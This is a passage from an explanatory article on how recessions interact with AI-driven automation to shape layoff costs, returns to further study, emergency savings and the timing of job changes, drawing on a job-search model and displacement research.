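| Recession | 6 per cent | 3.3 years of pay | $8,900 |
| Recession in which her employer automates | 10 per cent | 3.3 years of pay | $14,900 |

The most important assumption for her is that recessions speed up automation. It adds $6,000 to her expected loss for a single year, even if a layoff costs her no more than in past recessions. It would probably cost her more, since other insurers would be automating too. If AI cut clerical hiring by 50 per cent in a recession, and the recession cut the remainder by 30 per cent, the job-search model would give her a 5.3 per cent chance of finding work each month and an average wait of 19 months.

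If automation instead proceeds at the same speed in good years and bad, a recession changes her prospects less. She may still lose her job, but she will have had more warning. A boom is risky for her because rising sales keep her employed while the need for her work shrinks, so she may have little reason to look elsewhere until hiring has slowed.

The timing of a layoff mattered much less for older men. Those aged 51 to 60 lost 1.7 years of pay after a layoff in an expansion and 2.1 years in a recession. These losses were between 23 and 31 per cent of what they could have expected to earn over the next ten years. An older clerk therefore has good reason to worry about automation even without a recession.

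### Going back to study

A year of study costs less in a recession because the student gives up less paid work. In the model, someone who starts looking for a job in a normal economy can expect to work for 6.3 of the next 12 months. With AI and a recession together, that falls to 4.2 months. At a wage of $5,000 a month, a one-year course costs about $31,000 in lost wages in normal times and $21,000 in the recession, plus fees.

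In the United States, more people enrol in college during downturns, mostly at two-year community colleges. *Skill Substitution, Expectations, and the Business Cycle* (Leibing, 2026) cites several studies that show this, but found the opposite among 6.3 million German school-leavers qualified for university. When unemployment was one percentage point above its trend, the share who enrolled fell by 2.1 percentage points. Fewer eventually graduated from traditional universities, while slightly more graduated from applied universities, where courses are more practical.

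A survey of German students suggests a reason. In downturns, they expected a degree to be worth less, but their view of apprenticeships hardly changed. Leibing points out that this belief conflicts with other research, which found that graduates, especially those with general skills, were less vulnerable to recessions. The students seem to have assumed that current conditions would last.

American students who are turning away from computing in 2026 may be making the same mistake, or they may be right if AI, rather than high interest rates, is causing the weakness in junior hiring. Past recessions can't settle this, because employers didn't yet have software that could do much of a graduate's first job. Those recessions do offer some support for learning general skills over training for one narrow task. But there is no evidence yet on which degrees will hold their value as AI improves, and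 current students will graduate before there is any.

Von Wachter finds that most of the scarring comes from conditions in the first year of work, so delaying entry until the economy recovers could avoid much of it. But nobody knows how long a recession will last, and other students may also delay and compete for the same jobs later.

### How much to save

Financial advisers often suggest saving three to six months of expenses. In the model, 62 per cent of job seekers in a normal economy would find work before six months of savings ran out. That falls to 41 per cent with AI and a recession, and to 35 per cent if the recession also increases AI's effect. Covering four in five job searches would take 10 months of savings in the first case, 19 in the second and 23 in the third.

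Few people can save that much, least of all new graduates, who usually can't claim unemployment benefit either. For them, cutting fixed costs or accepting a less suitable job may be more realistic. The model also assumes that people accept every offer and that their chances of finding work never get worse, so it can't help someone decide when to accept a poor offer.

Savings cover the gap between jobs but not the lower pay that often follows. A man who loses his job when unemployment is 8 per cent or higher loses 2.8 years of pay on average, and a full year without work would account for only one of those years. Maintaining skills that employers want could be worth more to an experienced worker than a few extra months of savings, though the displacement studies don't test which kinds of retraining work.

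### When to change jobs

Moving to a better-paying firm is much easier in a boom, so workers in shrinking occupations have a reason to look before a recession starts, especially those without degrees, who gain most from such moves. But new employees are more likely to lose their jobs when layoffs begin. Davis and von Wachter found that men with three to five years at a firm lost their jobs in mass layoffs more often than men with six years or more.

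The clerk who moves to a safer kind of work may gain even if she becomes the newest person in the office. The developer has less to gain from moving to a similar job at a firm that depends on venture capital, because he would give up his seniority and still have the same skills. Seniority protected workers less in the deep recession of the early 1980s, when firms laid off more of their long-serving staff.

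For someone who had to accept a poor first job, moving to another region later is the best-supported way to recover. Von Wachter cites evidence that graduates who moved recovered faster, though less educated workers did not get the same benefit. In Japan, where large firms recruit most graduates at university career fairs, those who missed out in a recession often spent years in unstable or part-time work. American graduates could face a similar barrier if employers stop training beginners and hire only experienced workers.
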